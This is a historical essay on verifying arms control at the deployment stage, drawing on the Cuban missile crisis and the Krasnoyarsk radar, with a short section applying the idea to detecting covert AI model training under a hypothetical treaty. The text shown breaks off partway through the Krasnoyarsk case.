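# Catching arms violations at deployment after production was missed: Cuba, Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and covert AI

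## Two chances to catch a violation

Arms control agreements limit or ban weapons, and verification means finding out whether the parties comply. A state that intends to cheat has to make the forbidden weapon and then, to gain anything from it, install it, hand it to a crew or use it. Rivals who fail to detect production therefore have a second chance to catch the violation once the weapon is in place or in use. In principle, an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) that forbade states to train certain models would offer the same second chance.

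Three episodes supply most of the historical evidence. In 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba while they were being deployed. The deployment broke assurances that Moscow had given Washington, but not an arms control treaty. In 1983, American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Iraq's nuclear weapons program before 1991 broke its promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build such weapons, and most of the program became known only after a war had let inspectors in.

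### The plant and the base

Long-range missiles illustrate the difference between production and deployment. Production happens in a plant, such as the one in Votkinsk where Soviet and then Russian workers assembled these missiles. Deployment begins when a missile travels to a base, where a crew puts it on a launcher and keeps it ready.

This gave American observers two places to look. Under treaties of 1987 and 1991, inspectors at Votkinsk watched for more than twenty years what came out of the plant, as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, a 2010 committee report on the New START treaty, recounts. The post closed when the 1991 treaty expired, and New START did not bring it back. Instead, Russia had to announce each new solid-fueled missile 48 hours before it left the plant, so that satellites could watch for it. American teams could also visit bases up to ten times a year,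 and there their hosts had to tell them where each missile was and how many warheads it carried. (The treaty has since expired; the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* discusses the consequences.)

In these treaties, "deployed" usually means ready to launch. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of a warhead, which counts as deployed on a usable missile but not in a warehouse. For Cuba and Krasnoyarsk, it is more useful to define deployment broadly, as putting the product in place or to work, whether or not it is ready yet.

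A missile can spend a long time in storage between the plant and the base, and stored missiles are hard to monitor. When the Senate was considering the first START treaty in 1992, Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, testified that his agencies would have difficulty counting mobile missiles that were not deployed. A large radar is produced and installed in a single step, because builders construct it on the site where it will operate.

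### Collecting evidence and judging it

Monitoring means collecting evidence, and verification means judging from that evidence whether a state is complying. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts monitoring as the first stage of verification, so the terms overlap. Analysts gather data, process them into a usable form, study them and decide whether the event they show is a violation. Officials then weigh how much it matters and choose a response. But monitoring may not produce enough evidence for a judgment. For example, SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty of 1979, forbade changes of more than 5 percent in the throw-weight (roughly the load a missile can carry) of an existing type of missile. The book supposes that instruments could establish a change of that size with only about 50 percent confidence, which would leave it unclear whether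 a state had complied even after monitoring had been done as well as possible.

SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of the same book, points out that evidence can prove that a state has broken an agreement, but no amount of it can prove complete compliance, because some violation may always go undetected.

A state can do much of its monitoring alone with national technical means, which are its own remote sensors and can be used without the consent of the state being observed. SIPRI notes that the treaties protecting national technical means from interference never defined them. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) lists high-resolution satellite photography, other satellite sensors, and signal receivers on land and at sea among them.

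On-site inspection is different because the inspected state has to let the inspectors in. It can settle questions that a photograph leaves open, and The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advises treaty designers to begin by asking whether the forbidden items are big and unmovable or small, mobile and easy to hide. But inspectors also see things they did not come to inspect. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a general trade-off in which the information that reassures one side about compliance can expose the other side's military weaknesses. This exposure may be so damaging that states prefer to have no agreement. Open societies can be reluctant too. The US-Soviet missile treaty of 1987 gave neither side a right to inspect anywhere at any time, and the Reagan administration defended the omission by saying that it did not want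 Soviet inspectors to have such a right on American soil.

Neither method is much use without cueing, which is information about where to point a sensor or send a team. High-resolution satellites of the 1980s took pictures only on command, so somebody had to choose the target. The National Research Council calls "knowing where to look" the main problem in finding hidden stocks of nuclear weapons. Satellites can easily spot purpose-built bunkers, so a cheat would choose an ordinary warehouse, and a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons. The council judges that the surest way to find a hidden stock is for someone who knows about it to reveal it.

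Cueing also shaped the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors regularly measure the material that a state has declared. To find facilities that a state should have declared but did not, they depend on their own limited information and on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker finds that the older safeguards system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, including Iraq's.

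### How much is enough

No system catches every violation, so governments need a standard for how much verification is enough. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggested something absolute and unattainable. They spoke instead of "adequacy", which they graded by levels of confidence from high to very low.

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the classic American statement of the standard during the debate over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. At the National Press Club on 15 December 1987, a week after the signing, he said that if the other side moved past the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States wanted to "detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". The State Department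 text of his remarks is in a file the CIA released as *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He gave a fuller version to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1988, which the U.S. Senate report of 2010 quotes. It adds the purpose of the response, saying that detection should come "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". He probably said this in his testimony of 28 January 1988, which Belcher (1988), in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*, covered for the *Washington Times*, though her article does not quote the sentence.

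Nitze's definition of "effective" verification is still the best definition of what an earlier generation called "adequate" verification: the ability to detect a significant violation early enough for the other side to respond effectively. This standard tolerates small violations, and large ones are statistically easier to find. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a large missile force carries forbidden extra warheads, and that inspectors examine *n* missiles at random. The chance that they find at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If they examine ten missiles, they have about a 65 percent chance of detecting cheating on one missile in ten, but just under a 10 percent chance of detecting cheating on one in a hundred. The U.S. Senate report likewise notes that more inspections and a bigger scheme both raise the odds of detection.

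The standard is less helpful than it seems in deciding which violations are significant. At the hearing that Belcher describes, Senator Jesse Helms cited military intelligence data indicating that the Soviet Union might have had up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 it declared. Nitze replied that the Soviet figures generally fell within the range of American estimates. No definition could settle that disagreement. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, went further and rejected the assumption that hidden violations would bring only insignificant advantages. Its leading example was the SS-25, a Soviet missile that it said violated SALT II. SIPRI is probably right that adequacy is ultimately a political and subjective notion, which groups with different interests will interpret differently.

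In 2010 the committee also objected that Nitze's definition left out deterrence, saying that the best verification persuades a state not to cheat at all. This criticism is fair to the sentence he gave the Senate but not quite fair to Nitze, who had immediately added at the Press Club that the ability to detect and respond would deter cheating. According to SIPRI, verification deters secret violations of military significance but does little against a state that stretches an ambiguous clause to see what happens.

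### What a second chance depends on

Nitze's defense of the INF Treaty is also the clearest early argument for relying on late detection. He conceded that the Soviets might hide some missiles, but argued that they could not test them, train troops to operate them or maintain bases for them without American observers noticing, and that without those things the missiles would not be a significant force. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that William Colby, a former CIA director, told the same committee three weeks later that the Soviets could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons" but not an effective military force.

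The argument is good for missiles of that kind because they need crews, bases and test flights, but not all weapons do. According to the National Research Council, stored nuclear warheads need only periodic inspection and the replacement of a few parts, and a state could do both without attracting attention.

Relying on a second chance to catch a violation depends on five conditions. The list is a reconstruction. SIPRI's stages are the closest match, but they begin with gathering data and leave out the first and fourth conditions.

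1. Deployment leaves a signature, an observable trace that tells the forbidden activity apart from ordinary ones. Missile bases have one. A stored warhead barely does: its radiation is easy to shield and, even without shielding, detectable only within about 100 meters.

2. Someone is looking, with a suitable sensor or inspector, at the right place and the right time. This is where cueing comes in.

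3. Analysts read the evidence correctly. They can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm over something innocent, and a system that guards harder against one error becomes more prone to the other.

4. Warning time remains. Warning time is the interval between detecting a violation and the moment it gives the violator a usable advantage. When the Senate approved New START, it required the president to certify every year that American monitoring would give "timely warning" of any Russian preparation to break out of the limits, as the Congressional Record (2010) shows.

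5. A response can undo the gain. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program left the United States, in the U.S. Senate report's telling, with little to do except publicize the evidence and prepare for an attack in case of war. Under New START, by contrast, the United States kept spare warheads that it could load onto existing missiles, and this promised to cancel much of what a Russian violation could win.

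All five conditions have to hold, so the approach is less likely to succeed than any one condition suggests. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the approach would succeed about one time in three. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Waiting for deployment often gives a better signature, because a weapon in the field is harder to disguise than a part on a workbench, but it leaves less warning time because the weapon is closer to use. The warning time needed to meet the fourth condition depends on how fast a government can respond. A week is enough for a government that can respond in a day, but one that must first build a matching weapon needs years.

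### The same two stages in AI

The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers, called weights. During training, thousands of specialized chips process enormous quantities of data and gradually adjust the weights until the model performs well. Analysts measure this computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Training is therefore production, and Baker's proposals for verifying AI treaties concentrate on it because it needs so many chips. Running the model means giving it questions or tasks and using the finished weights to compute the answers. Running it on real tasks is deployment, even if the only user is the organization that trained it. The weights can also sit unused on a disk, like a warhead in a warehouse, but they are easy to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. So there are also two chances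 to detect a covert model, one during training and one after it is put to use, though it is disputed whether the second would come in time.

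## Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

Moscow was free to build medium-range missiles, so American intelligence missed its early opportunity in the spring and summer of 1962, when the Soviet Union prepared some of them for Cuba and shipped them. American spy planes had stayed out of Soviet airspace since the Soviets shot one down in 1960. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (2017), satellites passed over too rarely, and their images showed too little detail, to catch missile regiments leaving their garrisons. In *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review for the agency's director, Lehman (1962) identified only one trace of the planning, a personal message, intercepted in April, to a Russian in Cuba who had once been at a missile test range.

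### The shipment and its disguise

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided on the deployment in the spring of 1962. He planned to send five missile regiments, three with the SS-4, which had a range of up to 2,500 kilometers, and two with the SS-5, which had twice that range. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen 2002) describes how few people knew of the plan. Five officers did the early planning, a colonel wrote out the proposal by hand so that no secretary would see it, and couriers carried messages that would normally have been transmitted in code. The operation was code-named Anadyr, after a river that flows into the Bering Sea, and the army issued the troops skis and fleece-lined parkas to suggest a cold destination. Ships' captains learned where they were going from an envelope that they could open only in the Atlantic. They declared false cargoes and kept the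 soldiers below deck, where the temperature could pass 120 degrees Fahrenheit.

The shipping was too heavy to hide. The first vessels reached Cuba in the last week of July, and by 9 August, according to Lehman, the CIA had told President Kennedy that about 32 ships were involved and that it believed at least half were carrying arms. It could not tell what kind. As late as 29 August, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's counterpart to the CIA, thought the traffic probably reflected growing trade.

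Statsenko (1962), in *Report of Major-General Igor Demyanovich Statsenko, Commander of the 51st Missile Division*, told his superiors how his men kept the missiles secret while moving them inland. Convoys drove only between midnight and five in the morning. The men wore Cuban uniforms and used memorized Spanish phrases instead of Russian. Cuban soldiers and police closed the roads, using staged car accidents with "injured" passengers as a pretext. An hour or more before each missile convoy set off, a decoy column of Cuban trucks left along a false route.

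Soviet diplomats denied the deployment. On 4 September the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, that Cuba would receive no surface-to-surface missiles. Dobrynin's own government had not told him the truth, which made him more convincing.

### McCone's dissent and the September estimate

John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, suspected missiles before he had any evidence of them. He raised the possibility on 10 August and again with the president later that month. *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) explains that he persuaded few people because he was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration and had also suggested, in August, faking a provocation against the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Fidel Castro.

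On 29 August a U-2, the CIA's high-altitude spy plane, photographed sites in western Cuba for the SA-2, the antiaircraft missile that had shot down a U-2 in 1960. Most officials took this calmly, since Moscow had supplied the same missile to other friendly governments. But on 10 September CIA director John McCone cabled from his honeymoon in France that he found the "extensive costly defenses" hard to explain and thought they were quite possibly meant to hide something like medium-range missiles.

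He was right that the Soviets would deploy missiles, but he expected them only after the air defenses were complete, as did nearly everyone else who took the possibility seriously. The CIA study *Khrushchev's Miscalculated Risk* (1964) found that the Soviets had deployed the missiles and air defenses at the same time, and did not run the air defenses as a single system until 27 October. Officials who were waiting for the defenses to be finished thought they still had weeks before the missiles arrived.

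On 19 September, at least ten days after the first SS-4 missiles reached Cuba, the intelligence agencies approved a joint forecast, Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62. In its conclusions, released as CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), they judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Castro's government and knew that an offensive base might provoke the attack it hoped to deter. They acknowledged that missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base more likely and considered either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

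Lehman called the judgment about Soviet risk-taking "gravely in error", but added that the agencies were almost unanimous and that no eyewitness report of the missiles had yet reached Washington. McCone was not satisfied with this, and on a draft published by the National Security Archive he put a question mark beside the claim that there had been no valid reports of an offensive buildup. The day after the estimate appeared, the CIA circulated an agent's report quoting a speaker who claimed on 9 September that Cuba had "many mobile ramps" for intermediate-range rockets.

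How much harm the estimate did is less clear. Officials had restricted reconnaissance flights nine days before it, so it cannot have caused the restrictions. Lehman found no sign that anyone had used it to argue against flights, while Holland thinks it made the restrictions harder to reverse. The assumption behind the estimate, that Khrushchev would not take such a risk, probably helped keep them in place.

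### The photo gap

Until September, U-2s flew the length of Cuba about twice a month. On 30 August one strayed over Soviet territory in the Far East, and on 8 or 9 September another, with a pilot based in Taiwan, went down over China. On the morning of 10 September McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, gave the committee that set the U-2's targets half an hour to answer three questions, including whether anyone planning the flights might want to provoke an incident.

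That afternoon the CIA asked for two long flights over the parts of Cuba it had not yet covered. Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected, and the officials settled on four short flights. Two would stay over international waters, and two would briefly cross parts of southern and eastern Cuba. All four avoided the known SA-2 sites. Lehman saw in retrospect that those sites surrounded the areas where the Soviets were about to install their missiles, so the flights could not have found the missiles even if everything had gone well.

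The CIA launched a U-2 only when forecasters expected less than 25 percent cloud cover, and on 20 of the program's 26 days the weather over its targets was too bad for a flight. A satellite passed over western Cuba around 1 October, but there was too much cloud and its camera's resolution was too low to show the sites.

Holland argues that political caution caused the delay, and that the weather did so much damage only because caution had split one long flight into four short ones, each of which needed a clear day. Lehman's dates support him. According to Lehman, the earliest a camera could have caught missile equipment near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, was 17 September. U-2s flew successfully elsewhere over the island on 26 and 29 September. If the skies over the west were as clear, a flight there on either day might have found the missiles more than two weeks before they were discovered.

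Lehman pointed out in Kennedy's defense that the president had authorized every flight put to him. Holland considers this only technically true, because Rusk and Bundy had in effect told the CIA that they would refuse anything bolder. Lehman's review is not wholly impartial on such points, since in a covering note he drew attention to his own attempt "to write around the President's role" in restricting what the agency could publish about suspected offensive weapons. He estimated that without those restrictions Kennedy might have heard of suspicious activity around San Cristóbal just over a week earlier.

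### How the CIA learned where to look

The CIA had many reports of missiles in Cuba, but few were believable. Lehman counted 211 reports in its files from before 1962 about missiles or related activity there, and every one was false or mistaken. From May 1962 the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which analyzed the U-2's film, checked refugees' and agents' stories against its photographs. It had examined 138 by early October. Only three described missile activity that it could not link to the air and coastal defenses, and the photographs contradicted all three.

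By September, many people were also reporting in good faith the defensive missiles they had seen, and an untrained witness could not easily tell an SA-2 from a more dangerous missile. A former Cuban intelligence officer, whose account Hansen uses with some caution, claims that Havana deliberately added to the confusion. He says it leaked accurate news of the missiles through exile groups that the CIA distrusted, and in late September released some 17,000 intercepted letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles. The CIA paid no attention, according to him.

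Even so, the CIA's analysts picked out the right reports. One refugee had seen a convoy carrying long canvas-covered objects in Havana on 12 September. When questioned, he said the objects resembled SS-4s. Another had seen a convoy heading toward San Cristóbal on 17 September. After the second report arrived on 27 September, the analysts tentatively concluded that both men had seen the same convoy, although the sightings were five days apart. Between 1 and 3 October they prepared a card to request photographs of an area bounded by four towns, with particular attention to the SS-4.

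The sources disagree about what determined the flight's route. Lehman credits the two refugees. Holland gives more weight to an agent inside Cuba, whose report of 7 September, in secret writing, gave coordinates for "very secret and important work" near San Cristóbal and agreed with the refugees' stories. McCone wrote in December 1962 that suspicion of missiles had not determined the route. That is hard to reconcile with Lehman's record of the decisive meeting, where the first recommendation was to fly over the suspected missile site. McCone wanted the restrictions lifted on principle, whatever refugees reported, and this may have influenced his account.

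The first sighting is also hard to reconcile with Statsenko's list of ships, in which no missiles landed at Mariel, the port that served the western sites, until 16 September. If he was right, it is unclear what the refugee saw in Havana four days earlier.

Seven to ten days passed between the analysts' match and the meeting that acted on it. Lehman blamed the procedures for approving U-2 flights, which dated from missions over the Soviet Union. Holland adds that CIA officers feared their superiors would discount a request from the agency alone, so they asked a colonel at the Defense Intelligence Agency to put it forward.

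### The flight of 14 October

On 4 October McCone, back in Washington, complained to the group of senior officials overseeing Cuba policy that no aircraft had photographed the western end of the island for over a month. On 9 October the group recommended one quick flight over the San Cristóbal area, and Kennedy approved it. A CIA officer had estimated a one-in-six chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba, although Holland thinks this figure applied to a longer mission.

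Bad weather and the need to train an Air Force pilot on the CIA's more powerful U-2 delayed the flight until 14 October. Major Richard Heyser took 928 photographs in six minutes, over ground that no U-2 had photographed for 45 days. He did not follow the planned track exactly, but his path crossed it over San Cristóbal.

The film reached the interpreters on the morning of 15 October, and before four in the afternoon they had identified medium-range missiles. They worked quickly because they already knew what an SS-4 unit looked like. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had supplied technical details of the missiles and of how Soviet units set them up in the field. The interpreters could also compare the film with years of U-2 and satellite photographs. The unit was hard to mistake, with its launchers, missiles, fuel trucks and hundreds of meters of thick cable. The State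 Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* shows that by 18 October American experts had counted at least eight launchers and sixteen missiles at two sites in western Cuba.

The photographs were taken on 14 October, 35 to 37 days after the first missiles arrived, depending on the source. Statsenko dated their arrival to 9 September, when the freighter Omsk docked at Casilda, on the south coast. Lehman thought the same ship reached Mariel, on the north coast, on 7 or 8 September, and Hansen gives Mariel on the 8th. The port matters more than the date because cargo landed at Casilda went to the regiment in central Cuba. If the missiles landed there, the central sites may have held them well before the end of September, when Lehman thought the first ones reached those sites.

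### How careless the Soviets were

The Soviets took great trouble to hide the missiles at sea and on the roads, but then left them in the open. They used tarpaulins, nets and mud as camouflage only after Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October. In its 1964 study, the CIA interpreted this delay as deliberate. It reasoned that Soviet leaders knew what a U-2 could see, so they must have judged that the United States would tolerate the missiles or at least not use force to remove them.

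Later Soviet evidence fits that explanation poorly. In late August the Cubans proposed announcing the deployment, but Khrushchev insisted on secrecy. The marshal he had sent to Cuba believed the missiles could be installed without the Americans finding out, and another official told Khrushchev they would blend in with the palm trees. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, thought only someone ignorant of military matters could have believed this. Khrushchev seems to have followed bad advice about concealment.

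Some of the exposure was unavoidable. Statsenko reported that the Cuban government allowed no more than 400 to 450 hectares for each site, which crowded the equipment together. Much of the terrain had little vegetation. The ground was too wet for dugouts, so his men lived in tents, which gave away their positions. He was more critical of the schedule and thought it had been a mistake to send missiles on the first ships. At times missile regiments were the only units unloading at any Cuban port, which made them harder to disguise.

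Better camouflage would therefore probably have delayed the discovery without preventing it, since canvas can cover a missile trailer but cannot hide its size. The Soviets also made discovery easier by not firing on American reconnaissance planes. Gribkov recalled that commanders could not switch on the full air defense system because it was meant to stop an air attack on the missiles, not to prevent photography. On 27 October, with the system running, an SA-2 shot down a U-2 over Cuba. An earlier shootdown would have deprived the United States of its photographs, but it would also have strongly suggested that the Soviets had something to hide.

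### Whether the photographs came in time

Statsenko dated the first regiment's readiness to 20 October, six days after the photographs were taken. Those six days overstate how early the search found that regiment. It was in central Cuba, near Sagua la Grande, and a State Department document records that Americans first identified the sites there on 17 October, three days before the regiment was ready.

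By 20 October, American analysts thought that a different site, near San Cristóbal, might already be fully ready and that a second could be by 25 October. Statsenko, however, described the western regiments as still struggling with engineering work in the rain. The two sides may have meant different things by readiness. The State Department's *Supplement 2 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, written on 21 October, distinguished a site that could fire some missiles in an emergency from one that could fire its whole first load within six to eight hours and then reload. Gribkov later claimed that only about half of the 36 operational SS-4s had been ready for fueling, which took 18 hours, and that none had a flight program. In 1964 the CIA still could not determine how ready the missiles had been.

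The dispute over the photo gap stems from this narrow margin. Holland grants that American intelligence succeeded, but only narrowly. If the discovery had come a week or ten days later, officials would have learned about the missiles and that they might already be ready for use at the same time, with less time left before the congressional elections of 6 November. Kennedy used the available days to decide on a naval blockade, which the administration called a quarantine, instead of an immediate attack.

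Bundy replied in his 1988 memoir that "the decision to look harder was made in time", although he admitted that officials would have made it sooner if they had listened to McCone. Raymond Garthoff, a leading historian of the crisis, argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would have changed nothing. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, Coffey denies that there was an intelligence failure and wonders why historians spend so long on the subject.

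Garthoff may well be right about an earlier discovery, but Holland asks about a later one, which matters more for judging whether late detection is dependable. Nobody in Washington had chosen the six-day margin, and another spell of cloudy weather could have used it up.

Holland's case also has a weakness, because by Statsenko's dates a regiment was ready two days before Kennedy spoke on 22 October, and Khrushchev still gave way. So the US response could succeed without finding every missile before it could fire. If Kennedy only had to act before the full medium-range force was complete, which the CIA expected around mid-November, he had about a month.

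The missiles easily met the first of the five conditions for relying on a second chance, since their signature was strong. The second was not met for most of September and early October, because nobody was looking at the right part of the island. Analysts misjudged Soviet intentions but read the photographs correctly. Warning time was sufficient, though the margin depends on which advantage one counts. The United States could undo the gain because it had overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba and far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

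### What the search missed

From 16 October U-2s could fly over Cuba without restriction, and a week later low-level aircraft joined them. These flights still failed to find the nuclear warheads, the weapons' most important component. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA map, “Reconnaissance Objectives in Cuba”* (2022), the first warheads reached Cuba on 4 October and the last left on 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them there.

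The shipments included 36 warheads for the SS-4s, a figure Gribkov published in 1994. Statsenko's technicians had finished testing the ones in storage by 15 October, the day photo interpreters found the missiles. In February 1964 the CIA called its evidence too "ambiguous and inconclusive" to judge whether the warheads had been in Cuba. The freighter Aleksandrovsk carried another 24 warheads, for the SS-5s, but its crew never unloaded them and the missiles never arrived.

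The smaller weapons were a worse surprise. The Miami Herald gives a total of 98 tactical (battlefield) nuclear warheads for short-range Luna rockets and FKR-1 cruise missiles, which brings the total with the others to 158. Refugees had reported Luna launchers by 18 October, but interpreters did not yet have a photograph to confirm them. Gribkov disclosed the tactical warheads at a conference in Havana in January 1992. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former defense secretary, then said he had not known of them (Los Angeles Times, 1992), although some intelligence reports had mentioned them.

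Washington also undercounted the troops. In mid-September the CIA estimated that about 4,200 Soviet technicians were in Cuba. Hansen writes that by late October about 41,900 Soviet personnel were on the island, four times as many as American intelligence believed. He takes the figure from Gribkov's 1994 book, so it was public by then at the latest.

These errors could have been disastrous in an invasion. The tactical nuclear warheads were still in Cuba on 13 November. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 13* shows that American officers reviewed their invasion plan that day and judged it workable "in a non-nuclear environment".

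### An accomplished fact, and the withdrawal

Khrushchev had planned to reveal the missiles himself in November, when most of them would be in place, by visiting Cuba and publishing the treaty governing the deployment. He expected Kennedy to accept them, as Khrushchev had accepted the American missiles in Turkey. He had to improvise when the missiles were discovered in photographs and Kennedy announced the discovery and the blockade on 22 October. Several ships were still at sea then, and the SS-5 sites were weeks from completion.

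On 28 October, under US military pressure and in exchange for concessions, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the weapons that Washington called offensive. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The secret promise remained unconfirmed for nearly thirty years.

Kennedy and Khrushchev had intended United Nations inspectors to watch the missiles leave, but Castro refused to admit them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* recounts that the United States had to check from the air and the sea instead. This was enough for the missiles, because they were large and had to leave by ship. Coffey explains that once surveillance of the ships indicated that Moscow was keeping its word, Kennedy stopped monitoring the missiles and turned to the other weapons he wanted removed. The most important were 42 Il-28 light bombers.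 Flights over their bases showed that Soviet crews were still assembling them. Kennedy risked the agreement by pressing for their removal, and on 20 November Khrushchev announced that the bombers would go.

Nobody checked the warheads in this way. The Aleksandrovsk sailed on 5 November with the 24 warheads for the SS-5s and the 36 for the SS-4s (Norris 2012, *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*). The agreement did not cover the tactical weapons, because Kennedy did not know about them and Khrushchev had not mentioned them. According to the Carnegie Corporation, Moscow at first intended to leave them in Cuba secretly, and the Cubans wanted to keep them. On 22 November Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, told the Cuban leaders that the Soviet Union would remove the weapons. Soviet crews loaded them onto a ship on 30 November, and it left the next day.

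## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

The missiles in Cuba became a threat within weeks of arriving, but a large radar takes years to build. The negotiators of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty relied on that long construction time when they chose what to limit.

### The treaty's radar rules

The treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Under a 1974 amendment, each could keep one defended site with at most 100 interceptors, far too few to stop an attack by thousands of warheads.

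Missile defenses need one radar to pick up incoming warheads and others to track them closely enough to predict their paths and guide interceptors to them. Phased-array radars suit this work because they steer their beams electronically, without turning the antenna, and can track many objects at once. But both countries also wanted such radars to warn of an attack, track satellites and observe each other's missile tests, so the negotiators could not ban them outright. Article VI instead required any new early-warning radar to stand on the periphery of the country and face outward. An agreed statement attached to the treaty ruled out other large phased-array radars, except at permitted defense sites and test ranges, or for tracking objects in space and verifying treaties.

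An outward-facing radar on the border covers almost none of the country behind it, so it is poorly placed to direct a defense of the interior, and it is also easy to attack. The rule's main benefit, however, was early warning. In July 1988 Colin Powell, President Reagan's national security adviser, sent him a staff paper on the radar, published as *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. It reported that the legal and policy experts of all the agencies agreed that the limit on large radars was essential to the treaty, because these radars take years to build and their construction therefore gives warning that a country is preparing a nationwide defense.

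Interceptors would give much less warning than radars. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*, published in early 1985, pointed out that nobody could count small interceptors in storage without visiting the factories and depots. A state could therefore stockpile them secretly and deploy them late. But the defense could not work until its slowest component was ready, so rivals could concentrate on watching that component. Their warning time would be its construction time minus the delay before they noticed it. If a radar took eight years to build and went unnoticed for two, they would still have six years of warning. The same reasoning led the negotiators to ban mobile defenses, which need little site preparation and could appear quickly.

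Michael Lewis, a physicist, wrote in *Krasnoyarsk radar* (The Christian Science Monitor, April 1985) that the treaty made cheating apparent long before it could matter militarily. Such early detection can make verification adequate without better sensors, but it requires a component that is indispensable and slow to build, and it is not obvious that AI has one.

The exception for space tracking was a weakness in the radar rules because it depended on a radar's purpose. The owner could misrepresent that purpose, and a photograph could show only where the radar stood and which way it faced.

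### Found in mid-construction

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a phased-array radar under construction near Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) attributed the discovery to a routine sweep, which suggests that nobody had been looking for a radar there.

The most detailed declassified account of the site is *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), by the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which had identified the missiles in Cuba. The radar had a transmitter building and a receiver building, 840 meters apart. The transmitter's antenna was 45 meters long and 37 meters high, and the receiver's was 95 meters long and would apparently be 86 meters high. The antennas faced northeast across eastern Siberia, and the nearest border was about 760 kilometers to the south. By the time of the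 first photograph, workers had finished the frame of the transmitter building and covered about three-quarters of its antenna face with transmitting elements. Cloud hid the receiver that day, but about 90 percent of its frame was up when the interpreters first saw it.

The interpreters estimated when construction had begun by comparing the site with two other radars of the same type. At Sary-Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan, the transmitter had reached a similar stage about two years after the interpreters first saw disturbed ground. At Pechora, in northern Russia, they thought it had taken two and a half years. They concluded that construction at Abalakovo had been under way for two to two and a half years, which implies a start in about 1981.

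The comparison with Pechora may be wrong. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, used Russian sources to date the start of construction at Pechora to September 1975, about a year later than the American figures imply. It is also unclear from the report whether the interpreters counted back from July 1983 or from photographs taken some months later. The best estimate for the start at Krasnoyarsk is still 1981, but the site may have gone unnoticed for only about a year.

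The interpreters expected the outside of the radar to be complete by 1986, and by early 1985 the Los Angeles Times was reporting that the radar would operate in 1987. The 1987 date was probably too early. The Pechora radar went into operation in 1984, nine years after construction began and, as Podvig notes, five years behind schedule. Its builders had serious trouble with the computers that processed its data. At that pace, the radar near Krasnoyarsk would have been ready in about 1990.

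### How it was missed

The Los Angeles Times blamed cloud and the long Arctic night for the late discovery. The first photograph shows that cloud did interfere. The Arctic night is a weaker explanation, because the site is at 58 degrees north, more than 900 kilometers south of the Arctic Circle, and has long summer days. Weather and darkness could have delayed the discovery by some months, but they do not easily explain how a building site of this size went unseen through at least one summer and perhaps two.

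A lack of cueing probably explains more, since somebody had to choose what the satellites photographed. The interpreters had noticed the first disturbed ground at Sary-Shagan, a test range that American intelligence had good reason to watch. They had no comparable reason to search the forest around Abalakovo. The treaty may even have led them to look elsewhere, since an analyst looking for new early-warning radars would naturally start with the periphery, where the treaty required such radars to be.

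A similar failure in Cuba used up most of the time available. Near Krasnoyarsk, the Americans lost at most two and a half of the six years available, or of nine if construction had gone as slowly as at Pechora. Occasional routine sweeps were therefore enough to find the radar in time, but they would have been too infrequent for a weapon that could be finished in a year.

### Space tracking, early warning or missile defense

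The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal. American officials thought it was for early warning, which was illegal so far inland, and some suspected it was meant to direct a missile defense.

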